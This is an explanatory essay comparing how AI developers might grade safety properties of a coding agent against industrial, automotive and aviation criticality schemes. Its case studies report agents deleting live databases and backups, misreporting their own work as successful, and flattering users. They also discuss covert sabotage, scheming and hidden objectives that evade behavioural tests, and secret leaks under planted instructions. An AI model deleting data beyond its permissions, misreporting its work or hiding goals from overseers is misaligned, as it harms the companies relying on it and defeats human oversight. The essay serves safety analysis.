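# Deciding which AI safety properties deserve expensive assurance and which can stay heuristic

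## What has to be decided, and what counts as assurance?

In safety engineering, assurance means justifying confidence that a system will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely. Builders of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have long had to provide it, and AI developers now have a similar job. They have many requirements for their systems, such as keeping secrets, staying within permissions, refusing to help with weapons, and telling the truth about their own work. Each of these requirements is a safety property, a statement about what an AI system must or must not do.

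Training pushes a system towards all of these properties at once, but strong evidence has to be gathered for each one separately. That takes specialists' time, computing power and weeks before a release, and whatever a developer uses on one property is unavailable for the others. Costs vary enormously. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents with AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses which software tools to call and acts on the results) as offline tests. A developer can rerun the set on a new model for between $0.54 and $47. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that even a limited outside audit of a single system costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, though they describe the uncertainty as very high. So someone has to decide which properties get the expensive evidence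 and which rely on training, checks and repairs.

### One agent, seven properties

Take a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent to write and run code. The agent can read the company's files, run commands and reach some live systems. The company wants seven things from it:

- (a) it never deletes production data, the live data that the business runs on, without approval;
- (b) it never sends secrets, such as passwords or customer records, outside the company's network;
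- (c) it gives no help with biological weapons;
- (d) it does not covertly sabotage code or research;
- (e) it reports truthfully what it did;
- (f) it does not flatter users;
- (g) it follows the house coding style.

House style is on the list, though few people would call it a safety matter, because it needs the same reviewers and training effort as the other items. The rule on biological weapons is there because the coding tool runs on a general-purpose model, and an employee can type any question into it.

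Real incidents support the rule on production data. In April 2026, a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups. A 30-hour outage followed, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Data loss is also the most common harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, accounting for 32 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world damage. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary danger while doing its task.

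### Assurance and heuristic treatment

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will show a given harmful behaviour very rarely or not at all. They want a number for "rarely", such as once in a million demands. The number matters because risk is severity multiplied by frequency, so a developer who cannot make a failure less severe has to bound how often it happens.

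A bound on the failure rate that is more than adequate for one property can be too loose to be useful for another. Suppose the company's agent handles 10,000 tasks a day. A property that fails once in a thousand tasks fails ten times a day, and one that fails once in a million fails about once every hundred days. Ten lapses of house style a day are a nuisance, but even the lower rate would mean three or four unapproved deletions of production data a year.

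Assurance of a property means evidence and argument that justify a stated degree of confidence that the property holds. Heuristic treatment means maintaining the property through training, spot checks and later correction, without an argument that bounds how often it fails. A developer may still put months of work into a property it treats heuristically, and the failure rate may be tiny. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby welcome much recent work on AI reliability and grant that a good deal of it has succeeded, but hold that it "does not amount to assurance".

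A clean record is also weaker support than it looks. Wang and colleagues calculate that if a model does no harm in 30 runs of one of the rebuilt incidents, its true rate of harm on that test could still be as high as 11% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

Assurance is usually presented as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to be used in a particular way and setting. It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the rule on production data, the scope might be one version of the agent with a fixed set of tools and passwords. The objective might be at most one unapproved deletion in ten million tasks. The argument could be that the agent's own passwords do not permit deletion, that every deletion goes through a separate approval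 service, and that this service waits for a named person to approve it. The evidence would be configuration records, test logs and a review of the service's code. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the case has to persuade them otherwise.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the more critical, novel and uncertain a system is, the fuller the argument and evidence in its safety case should be. They trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire. They also acknowledge a lack of robust evidence that safety cases make industries safer, and say that a team gets little from a safety case it treats as paperwork.

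### The kinds of evidence

From cheapest to dearest, roughly, a developer can draw on:

- training and spot checks: the developer trains the behaviour in, and people look at samples of the output;
- monitoring in use: software or staff watch the agent's actions after release and raise an alarm;
- statistical testing: many runs on tasks that resemble real use, from which the developer calculates a bound on the failure rate;
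- red-teaming: skilled people try hard to make the system fail;
- interpretability audit: researchers examine the model's internal workings for hidden goals, knowledge or reasoning;
- outside audit: an independent organisation checks the developer's claims and practices, with access to information that is not public;
- formal proof: a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that a program or model meets a specification, meaning an exact statement of the property.

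The order is loose, because an outside audit may include red-teaming and a look at the model's internals. Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues guess at $1 million or more for an audit that lasts months, and several million a year for continuous oversight, which they consider very difficult or infeasible at present. They add that a cheaper level may be the right choice where a mistaken audit would do less harm.

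The cost of a proof depends almost entirely on its subject, and a proof about one small program can cost less than an audit of a company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes quantitative guarantees as neither common nor practical for the most capable AI systems today. It names narrower uses for formal verification: AI-written code, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the measures that contain the model.

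Spending more does not always increase confidence either. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort claims by the evidence that could support them. Behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, can be enough to show that bias is within a limit or that a dangerous ability is present. They cannot establish that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals the objective during the test produces the same results as a model that never had one. A larger test budget would not change this. Seth and Sankarapu think interpretability is necessary for such claims but still too immature to settle them.

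### Why coding style and sabotage cannot get the same effort

Severity is how much harm a failure does. Reversibility is how far people can restore what was harmed, which may be much less than how far they can restore the system. For example, a company can replace a leaked password within an hour, but it can't make leaked customer records private again. Detectability is how likely someone is to notice the failure, and how soon.

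When the agent breaks house style, a reviewer sees an oddly named variable, or an automatic formatter corrects the layout, and only a few minutes are lost. Sabotage might be a small weakness in a login check, or an altered experiment that makes a false result look true. The damage could be large, other people may build on the bad code for months, and the sabotage works only as long as nobody spots it. An expert who spends a week on assurance for house style achieves almost nothing. Sabotage clearly deserves more time, though it is hard to say how many weeks.

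It is harder to decide whether truthful reporting needs expensive assurance. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of the episodes the agent had misreported its own work, such as by saying that a test or an upload had succeeded when it had not. About 90% of all the episodes led only to wasted effort and lost trust, and just eleven, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. An AI model assigned those severity labels and matched the human experts only 64% of the time, so the 0.07% figure is rough. Based on these numbers, the company might leave truthful reporting to heuristics.

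The study counted an episode only if a developer noticed the failure and complained in the conversation. It therefore misses false reports that everyone believed, and it would miss any successful sabotage. The company also relies on the agent's reports to learn about its other failures. If the agent says it worked on a test database when it worked on the live one, the company takes longer to discover that data was deleted. Several of the incidents Wang and colleagues studied included a false account from the agent, so in their own tests a program inspects the files and databases and ignores what the agent reports.

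Another difficulty with flattery is that its failures are mostly small but there may be a great many of them, and it isn't obvious how to compare their total harm with that of one deleted database. A single compliment harms nobody, but an agent that praises an engineer's bad plan for storing passwords may do real harm, and the praise makes the engineer less likely to notice the plan's flaws.

### The model and the software around it

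Some safety properties depend on what the model produces. Others depend on the permissions, filters and approval steps in the software between the model's output and the company's systems. A developer can get different evidence for each kind.

Protecting secrets is the clearest case. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made agents write their actions as small programs in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. Before a program runs, a type checker (a tool that tests code against fixed rules) rejects it if it could send secret data to an outside destination. They tested two models in 131 trials each, most with planted malicious instructions and some with direct requests for the secrets. Neither model leaked anything with the checker on, but with it off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. In a broader set of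 attacks from another benchmark, one attack succeeded.

The protection did not depend on which model was running, so the developer can concentrate its evidence on the checker and about 1,000 lines of reusable code, without repeating the work for each new model. The guarantee does not cover leaks through the timing of operations, outside programs that the agent starts, or the correctness of the agent's work.

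The surrounding software also determines which hazards exist. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, even if none occurs for a long time. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approval for their agents' commands, on machines that held passwords for live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. No data was lost, because both were scratch tables that the developer meant to rebuild, but nothing in the setup would have stopped the same command on a table that mattered.

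Removing the hazard can do more than changing the model. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, and the report blamed development work that shared this database with the live site. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation in two versions, one with tests that used the live database and one with tests that used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half the sessions of the first version and in none of the 15 sessions of the second. Whether a deletion can be reversed can also depend on the surrounding software. At PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the main database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the cloud provider's own interface then wiped the backups.

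For the hypothetical company, the rules on production data and secrets can therefore rest largely on software that engineers can read, test and perhaps prove correct. House style is the least important property on the list, but it is also among the easiest to guarantee, since a formatter can enforce layout every time. Sabotage and flattery can't be controlled this way, because no permission setting can distinguish a deliberate mistake from an honest one, or flattery from deserved praise. Truthful reporting falls in between. Software cannot make the agent's account true, but someone can check it against an independent log of the agent's commands. For biological weapons, the company can put a filter around the model, but the filter has to judge the meaning of a conversation. It will probably be another AI model, so the company will face the same problem of evidence with the filter.

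Bloomfield and Rushby describe the older engineering practice behind this division, which was to separate the parts that control hazards from the parts that do the general work, and to keep the critical parts small and simple because they need the highest assurance. This works for deletion, but nobody knows how to do it for sabotage, where the part that needs assurance is the model itself.

Even properties of the model do not automatically carry over from one deployment to another. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), an agent safety benchmark, treats safety as a property of a model working through particular software in a particular environment, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation of 750 tasks in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. If the company tests a model for truthful reporting in a chat window and then gives it a command line and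 live passwords, it has to collect at least part of that evidence again.

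## How do aviation, industry and carmakers decide how much rigour a function needs?

Like the coding company, engineers who design chemical plants, cars and airliners have too many functions to examine each one to the highest standard. They grade each function by what happens if it fails, and this grade, called the function's criticality, determines how rigorously the developers must work. The best-known schemes are IEC 61508 for industrial electronics, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software.

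### IEC 61508: from a hazard to a level

A safety function is something a system does to keep equipment out of danger, such as shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes how engineers look for hazards and decide how much risk is tolerable. Where the risk is too high, they add a safety function with a target safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

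If the pressure in a reactor vessel would become dangerous once every ten years without protection, and the operator will tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years, the protection has to cut the risk by a factor of 500. If an automatic shutdown has to do all of that, it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which requires SIL 2. If a mechanical relief valve already handles nine out of ten pressure rises, the shutdown only has to cut the remaining risk by a factor of 50, and SIL 1 is enough. The same shutdown software can therefore need different levels in different plants.

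Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, gives the target bands, which differ between functions that wait for a rare emergency and functions in frequent or continuous use:

| Level | Rare use (less than once a year): chance of failure when needed | Frequent or continuous use: one dangerous failure in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
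| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

These targets are stricter than they may look. The sample safety case for the coding agent set an objective of at most one unapproved deletion in ten million tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, that is one deletion in 1,000 days, or 24,000 hours. The agent works continuously, so the right-hand column applies, and the objective allows about four times the failure rate that even SIL 1 permits.

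Engineers can often calculate whether a hardware part falls within its failure-rate band, because relays and valves wear out at rates that someone has measured. Software fails through design mistakes rather than wear. It fails whenever certain inputs reach such a mistake, which engineers call a systematic failure, and they have no table of rates for these failures. IEC 61508 therefore gives software teams a list of development techniques to follow for each safety integrity level (SIL), some "recommended" and some "highly recommended", with heavier demands at higher levels.

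According to *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005), Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced integrity levels because people thought that software failures could not be treated as probabilities. The failure-rate bands came later. A safety integrity level (SIL) now stands for both a failure-rate band and a list of methods, and much of the dispute over SILs is about whether using the methods achieves the failure rate.

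### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are likely to kill);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (E4 is more than 10% of driving time);
- controllability, from C0 to C3, meaning how easily the driver or other people could still avoid the harm (C3 means that fewer than 90% of them could).

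The combination gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or else QM (quality management). QM means that the carmaker's normal quality procedures are enough, which is about as close as the standard comes to heuristic treatment. If no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table: ten is D, nine is C, eight is B, seven is A, and anything lower is QM.

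Suppose a fault makes a car brake fully at motorway speed. A following lorry could hit it and kill someone, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on fast roads, so exposure is E4. Neither the driver nor the people behind have much chance to react, so controllability is C3. The sum is ten, which gives level D.

Each of the following changes, made alone, would lower the level. If the engineers limit the braking force so that at least 90% of the people involved could cope, controllability improves to C2 and the level falls to C. If at least 99% could cope, the level falls to B. It also falls to B if the fault could occur only in a situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time (exposure E2), or if the worst plausible result were bruises and a bent bumper (severity S1).

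Exposure measures how often the car is on the motorway, not how often the brake controller fails. Engineers set the level by assuming the failure has already happened, and the level determines how hard they must work to prevent it. A supplier therefore can't get a lower level by promising that its part is reliable.

The coding company could borrow most of this, but it would need its own severity scale because ISO 26262 counts only injuries to people. Exposure would be the share of sessions in which the agent can reach live data, and controllability would be the chance that someone steps in. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so it would get the worst controllability rating. Keeping live passwords out of most sessions would lower exposure, much as limiting braking force improves controllability.

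### DO-178C: objectives and second checkers

Aircraft engineers first classify how a failure would affect the flight, then assign the software a level based on the worst failure it could cause or contribute to. DO-178C sets objectives for each level and requires someone other than the author to check some of them.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independent checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
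| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

One objective sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

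The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of its objectives need independent checking. So much of the extra effort at level A goes into having a second person check work that level B already requires.

The level of rigour always applies to a function on a particular aircraft. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own.

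### Two weaker parts in place of a strong one

Level D work is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows decomposition, in which carmakers split a requirement between two independent parts, each of which can keep the car safe if the other fails. A level D requirement can be split into two parts at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. If QM counts as zero and A to D count as one to four, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. Engineers write the reduced level as B(D) to show that the original requirement was level D, and they must still combine the parts and show their independence to the level D standard.

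In the braking example, one computer could decide to brake, and a second with its own sensor and software would have to agree before the brakes apply full force.

Suppose each of the two parts fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both parts fail together once in a million demands. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both parts, they fail together roughly once in 90,000 demands, and most of the benefit of having a second part is lost.

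*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables both parts. In a common-mode failure, both parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. The PocketOS case looks like a common-cause failure, since a single interface at the cloud provider could destroy both the database and its backups.

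Independence between two components is harder to justify when both use AI. Two models with different names may have learned from the same data, and McDermid and colleagues expect such models to have similar limitations. They have the same concern about a safeguard that is a fine-tuned copy of the model it guards. If the coding company had a second copy of its agent approve the first copy's commands, the two together might give little more protection than one. A database rule that refuses deletions would be more independent, because it has much less in common with the agent.

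*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on verifying the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems while the car is running. Even so, engineers often can't quantify how much the redundancy helps. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that adding a second, differently built component makes a system more reliable. But developers can't simply assume that the two components fail independently, so their justified confidence rises less than the actual safety probably does. Bishop complained in 2005 that IEC 61508 gave no credit for using different subsystems, since the software in each one still had to meet the top-level SIL.

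### Failure mode and effects analysis

The schemes described so far grade whole functions, whereas failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual parts. Engineers list the parts of a design and each way a part could fail, then trace what the failure would do to the whole machine. McDermid and colleagues contrast FMEA with fault tree analysis, which starts from a known hazard and works down to its possible causes.

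For decades, carmakers gave each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplied them. Here a high detection score is bad, because it means that the planned tests would probably miss the problem before the product reaches a customer. Consider two faults:

- a steering column that can lock while the car is moving: severity 10, occurrence 4, detection 3, product 120;
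- air conditioning that cools too weakly: severity 5, occurrence 4, detection 6, product 120.

A team that ranks faults by the product of their scores would treat these two as equally urgent. One problem is that the scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a 9 but not necessarily twice as bad as a 5, so the product has no clear meaning. A team can also lower the product by adding an inspection, even if the fault is still just as deadly.

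In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three scores with a table. Engineers look up the scores in the table to find whether the priority for action is high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The steering fault gets a high priority and the air conditioning fault a low one. When the priority is high, the team has to improve its controls or write down why the existing ones are adequate.

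The table still depends on a believable occurrence score. Even a failure with a severity of 10 gets a low priority if its occurrence score is 1, which is reasonable for a bolt with a long service record. For covert sabotage by an AI agent, the team would have to guess the score, and an optimistic guess would put one of the most serious properties at the bottom of the list.

Khlaaf objects more generally to using FMEA for AI. The method suits hardware, where engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it breaks, but it misses harm that emerges from the whole system when no part has broken.

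### Does more prescribed rigour give fewer failures?

The case for sorting this way depends on the assumption that the methods for a higher level lead to fewer dangerous failures. In *Software Safety*, McDermid asked how much evidence there is that risk varies with the level, and discussed the advantages of evidence about the finished product.

Thomas told a safety conference in 2003 that SILs should be abandoned. His main evidence was a 2001 study by German and Mooney, who had run analysis tools over avionics code from levels A and B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. They found no significant difference between the two levels. The programming language seemed to matter far more. The C code had one anomaly in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a restricted language that supports automatic checking, had one in every 250. German and Mooney judged that about 1% of the anomalies had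 safety implications.

Thomas's conclusion that the stricter practices did not affect defect rates seems too strong. Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives, so the study compared two very rigorous processes and doesn't show whether level A code is better than level D code. It is fair evidence that moving from level B to level A does little to reduce defects, at least those that such tools can find.

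Bishop approached the link between methods and failure rates differently, with a formula for the worst-case failure rate. If software has N faults when a test of length T begins, and developers fix each fault after it has caused d failures, the failure rate at the end of the test is at most Nd/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The bound holds only if the software's later use resembles the test.

Bishop applied the formula to a real program of 200,000 lines, built by a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend suggested that one or two dangerous ones remained when final testing began. After 1,060 hours of that testing, the formula gave at worst one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 calls for at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without one, so the bound was cautious,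 but even Bishop's optimistic estimate was only 14,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system was safe enough anyway, because other protections around it dealt with many of its failures.

The size of the program explains much of this. Bishop estimates that a 10,000-line program developed with the same methods would have about 0.05 dangerous faults left on average, which would meet the SIL 1 target after 10,000 hours of testing. A list of techniques that doesn't account for size can't guarantee a failure rate. The effect of size is also another reason to keep the critical part small.

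Evidence from systems in service is more favourable to the schemes. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, collected public figures for SIL 4 railway signalling equipment and found about 710 million hours of operation with no known accident. Assuming one accident, to be cautious, gives a rate of 1.4 per billion hours.

But the SIL 4 target is for dangerous failures, and most dangerous failures don't lead to accidents. Hardly any figures for these failures are public, so Short estimated the ratio of failures to accidents from British trains that had passed stop signals, which had about one accident for every 500 potentially dangerous cases. If there are 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per accident, the data only support a claim of one dangerous failure in 1 to 10 million hours, which is SIL 2. Short reached the edge of SIL 4 only by adding guesses about equipment with no published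 figures. This doesn't show that the equipment missed its target, since the estimate assumed an accident that never happened. The study also covers only SIL 4 equipment, so it can't show that SIL 4 equipment does better than SIL 2 equipment.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer the best defence of aviation's approach. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves or to the hazard analysis behind them, and include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among these. Verification consists mostly of code review, automatic code analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but well understood.

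The practice as a whole has an excellent record, at least in aviation, but nobody seems to have shown that each step up the scale makes failures ten times rarer, as the SIL bands imply. The levels may also help indirectly, by forcing people to analyse hazards and justify their decisions to someone independent.

Thomas also argues that, even if the levels worked, reserving strong methods for high levels would make sense only if those methods cost more, and several projects that used them had far fewer defects and saved money. Thomas would therefore require a formal specification and a language with good checking tools for every safety system. This is persuasive for tools that pay for themselves by catching mistakes early, and a developer shouldn't ration those. But it doesn't apply to outside audits that cost several hundred thousand dollars, so somebody still has to decide where to use them.

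### Do the levels carry over to machine learning?

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that AI needs a safety integrity level (SIL) whenever it performs a safety task. Engineers set the level by looking at the consequences of failure, regardless of whether the control system uses relays, ordinary software or a neural network. A driving system or a nursing robot that lifts patients would need a SIL, while an assistance system normally would not if a person can always override it.

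Showing that the AI meets its level is much harder. IEC 61508 lists AI as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe read this as a rule about AI that corrects faults in a control system, so in their view AI could still serve as the control function itself. They propose treating a learned model as a statistical procedure with its own failure probability and giving it a share of the permitted failures.

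In one example, a classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. At SIL 1, the system may fail in at most 10% of demands. Half of this goes to the hardware and half to the AI. The AI's 5% is then split again, with 2.5% for misclassification and the rest for the chance that the classifier learned the wrong parameters from a limited sample. The calculation is already awkward for one measurement with a known bell-shaped distribution. At SIL 4 the allowed failure rate for the whole system would be 0.01%, and a real model has a huge number of inputs whose distribution nobody knows.

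A record of failure-free use could replace some of this analysis, but it must cover 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. With 1,000 copies running day and night, that would take about four months for SIL 1 and 34 years for SIL 4, and the system would have to stay the same and run in similar conditions throughout.

Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid the burden. Either the AI has no critical consequences, or a simple conventional system built to the necessary SIL checks the AI's dangerous decisions and blocks the bad ones. In the coding company, house style fits the first case and the approval service for deletions fits the second, but sabotage fits neither.

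ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, turns a similar idea into a classification. It notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI, and it sorts uses of AI on two scales. The first concerns what the AI does:

- A1: it is part of a safety system and can make decisions automatically;
- A2: it is part of a safety system but makes no such decisions, for example because it only helps with diagnosis;
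- B1 and B2: engineers use it only while developing the safety system, with the same distinction about automatic decisions;
- C: it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act;
- D: engineers have separated it so well that it cannot affect the safety function.

The second scale sorts the technology into three classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the text in full. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover part of the work and additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. The software libraries under a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

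At usage level D the class doesn't matter, and engineers apply the existing standards to the safety function around the AI. A coding agent that can delete live data only through a separate approval service is probably close to level D for that property. The filter against questions about biological weapons is level A1, because an AI model is the safety function and decides automatically. If a large language model counts as Class III, which seems likely, the company has no accepted way under this classification to show that the filter is good enough.

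In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) doubts that TR 5469 describes AI systems correctly. Ladkin reads TR 5469 as describing a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, so that engineers can assess the algorithm by familiar methods. That description doesn't fit adaptive control, where the learned part acts directly on the machine. In NASA's experiments with an F-15 fighter, for example, a neural network adjusted the commands to the aircraft's controls. Ladkin leaves language models aside, but an agent that issues its own commands is more like the fighter's controller than like a model that an algorithm queries for knowledge.

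Some of this criticism may not apply to the published text. Ladkin quotes a passage that pairs an algorithm with a model, but the published text pairs a model with its parameters, and it says that learned parameters can be too complex for anyone to analyse.

TR 5469 is also only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. The first part's requirements cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions, and are meant for use alongside the existing standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the page for that part from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

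The car industry has moved a little faster. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 fits into the ISO 26262 process. Engineers assign AI-related safety requirements to the part of the car that contains the model, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and all the non-AI parts.

Khlaaf's more fundamental objection is that the lists of methods assume people can determine what a system does by how they design and build it. This is roughly true of conventional software, where careful design removes mistakes from the behaviour. But the design of a machine-learning model, in Khlaaf's words, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A team could write and review its training code to the standard of DO-178C level A, and the model might still learn to sabotage. Khlaaf still wants rigour in the surrounding software, where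 ordinary bugs can be dangerous, and cites a numerical error that made a vehicle accelerate out of control.

This objection undermines the step after grading, in which the grade determines which methods to use and those methods justify confidence. The grading itself is mostly unaffected, since a deleted database is just as serious whatever deleted it.

Even grading is hard for a general-purpose model, because the severity of a mistake depends on where people use the model. Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system should work. Carmakers already do this for automated driving, and may approve a car for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets. The coding company could list the repositories, tools and live systems its agent may touch, then grade how severe deletions and leaks would be within those limits.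 The description would help less with biological weapons, because any employee can ask the agent about something outside it.

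## Which failures are too severe or too permanent to leave to heuristics?

The carmakers' severity scale ends at an injury that is likely to kill. Lawmakers who write rules for AI consider much larger disasters, while the coding company may fear a lost database that would put it out of business. To compare failures of such different sizes, people usually start by calculating expected loss. They multiply the loss from each possible failure by its probability and add up the results.

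Estimating expected loss works well for house style. If ten lapses a day each waste $2 of a reviewer's time, the expected loss is about $7,300 a year. The company could check that figure against a few weeks of records, because no lapse costs much more than any other.

### Why the average misleads

Failures that touch live systems vary far more in cost. Suppose the agent's vendor had a complete record of 100,000 failures at all its customers:

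| Cost of each failure | Number of failures | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 99,000 | $990,000 |
| $1,000 | 990 | $990,000 |
| $1 million | 9 | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 1 | $1 billion |

The average failure costs about $10,100, but a single failure accounts for 99% of the total cost. A vendor that sees a random 1,000 of these failures has about a 90% chance of missing all ten of the worst, and will then estimate the average cost at roughly $20.

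Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If failures that do ten times as much harm are a hundred times rarer, the largest ones add little to the expected loss, but if they are less than ten times rarer, the largest ones dominate it. In a common model, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α, with α above 1. The largest 1% of losses then make up 0.01^((α−1)/α) of the total, which is about 5% when α is 3 and 66% when α is 1.1.

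There seems to be no good estimate of α for AI agents. Tang and colleagues' sessions give a hint, since only eleven of their 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Those eleven would outweigh all the others together if each did about 1,500 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If an ordinary episode wastes ten minutes, each of the eleven would have to waste about six weeks of one person's work, and a lost production database could easily take longer to repair.

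A developer's own accounts can also understate rare, extreme losses. A company worth $20 million can lose no more than $20 million, so a billion-dollar accident costs it no more than a $20 million one, and other people bear the rest of the loss.

The largest terms in the sum therefore matter most, but they have the least evidence behind them. One response is to set a cut-off for harm and require strong evidence against any failure that could exceed it, even if its estimated probability is low.

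### Where lawmakers and developers put the cut-off

A dispute over a Google DeepMind safety case shows why the threshold for severe harm has to be an explicit number. In 2025 the company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It defined severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, but left the exact threshold open because it thought society should decide. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) replied in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that nobody can review a claim whose central term has no definition. They chose their own figure, based partly on a scale used by Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

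The reviewers seem right about this. DeepMind can say how large a harm its argument covers without deciding how much risk society should accept.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, and New York's similar RAISE Act set other cut-offs. New York's legislature first chose 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the amended act uses California's lower number. OpenAI's figures come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, whose criteria also include whether a harm would be irremediable. A House of Lords committee used another scale in 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

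| Who set it | People | Money | In a single incident? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 ("catastrophic risk") | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| Barrett and colleagues ("severe") | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion | Yes |
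| NPSA ("severe") | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds | Yes |
| House of Lords committee ("catastrophic") | More than 1,000 UK deaths | Tens of billions | Not stated |
| OpenAI ("severe") | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's. The two also imply different dollar values per person, though probably nobody intended either value. California's thresholds are 50 people or $1 billion, which is $20 million per person, while OpenAI's work out to something like $100 million per person.

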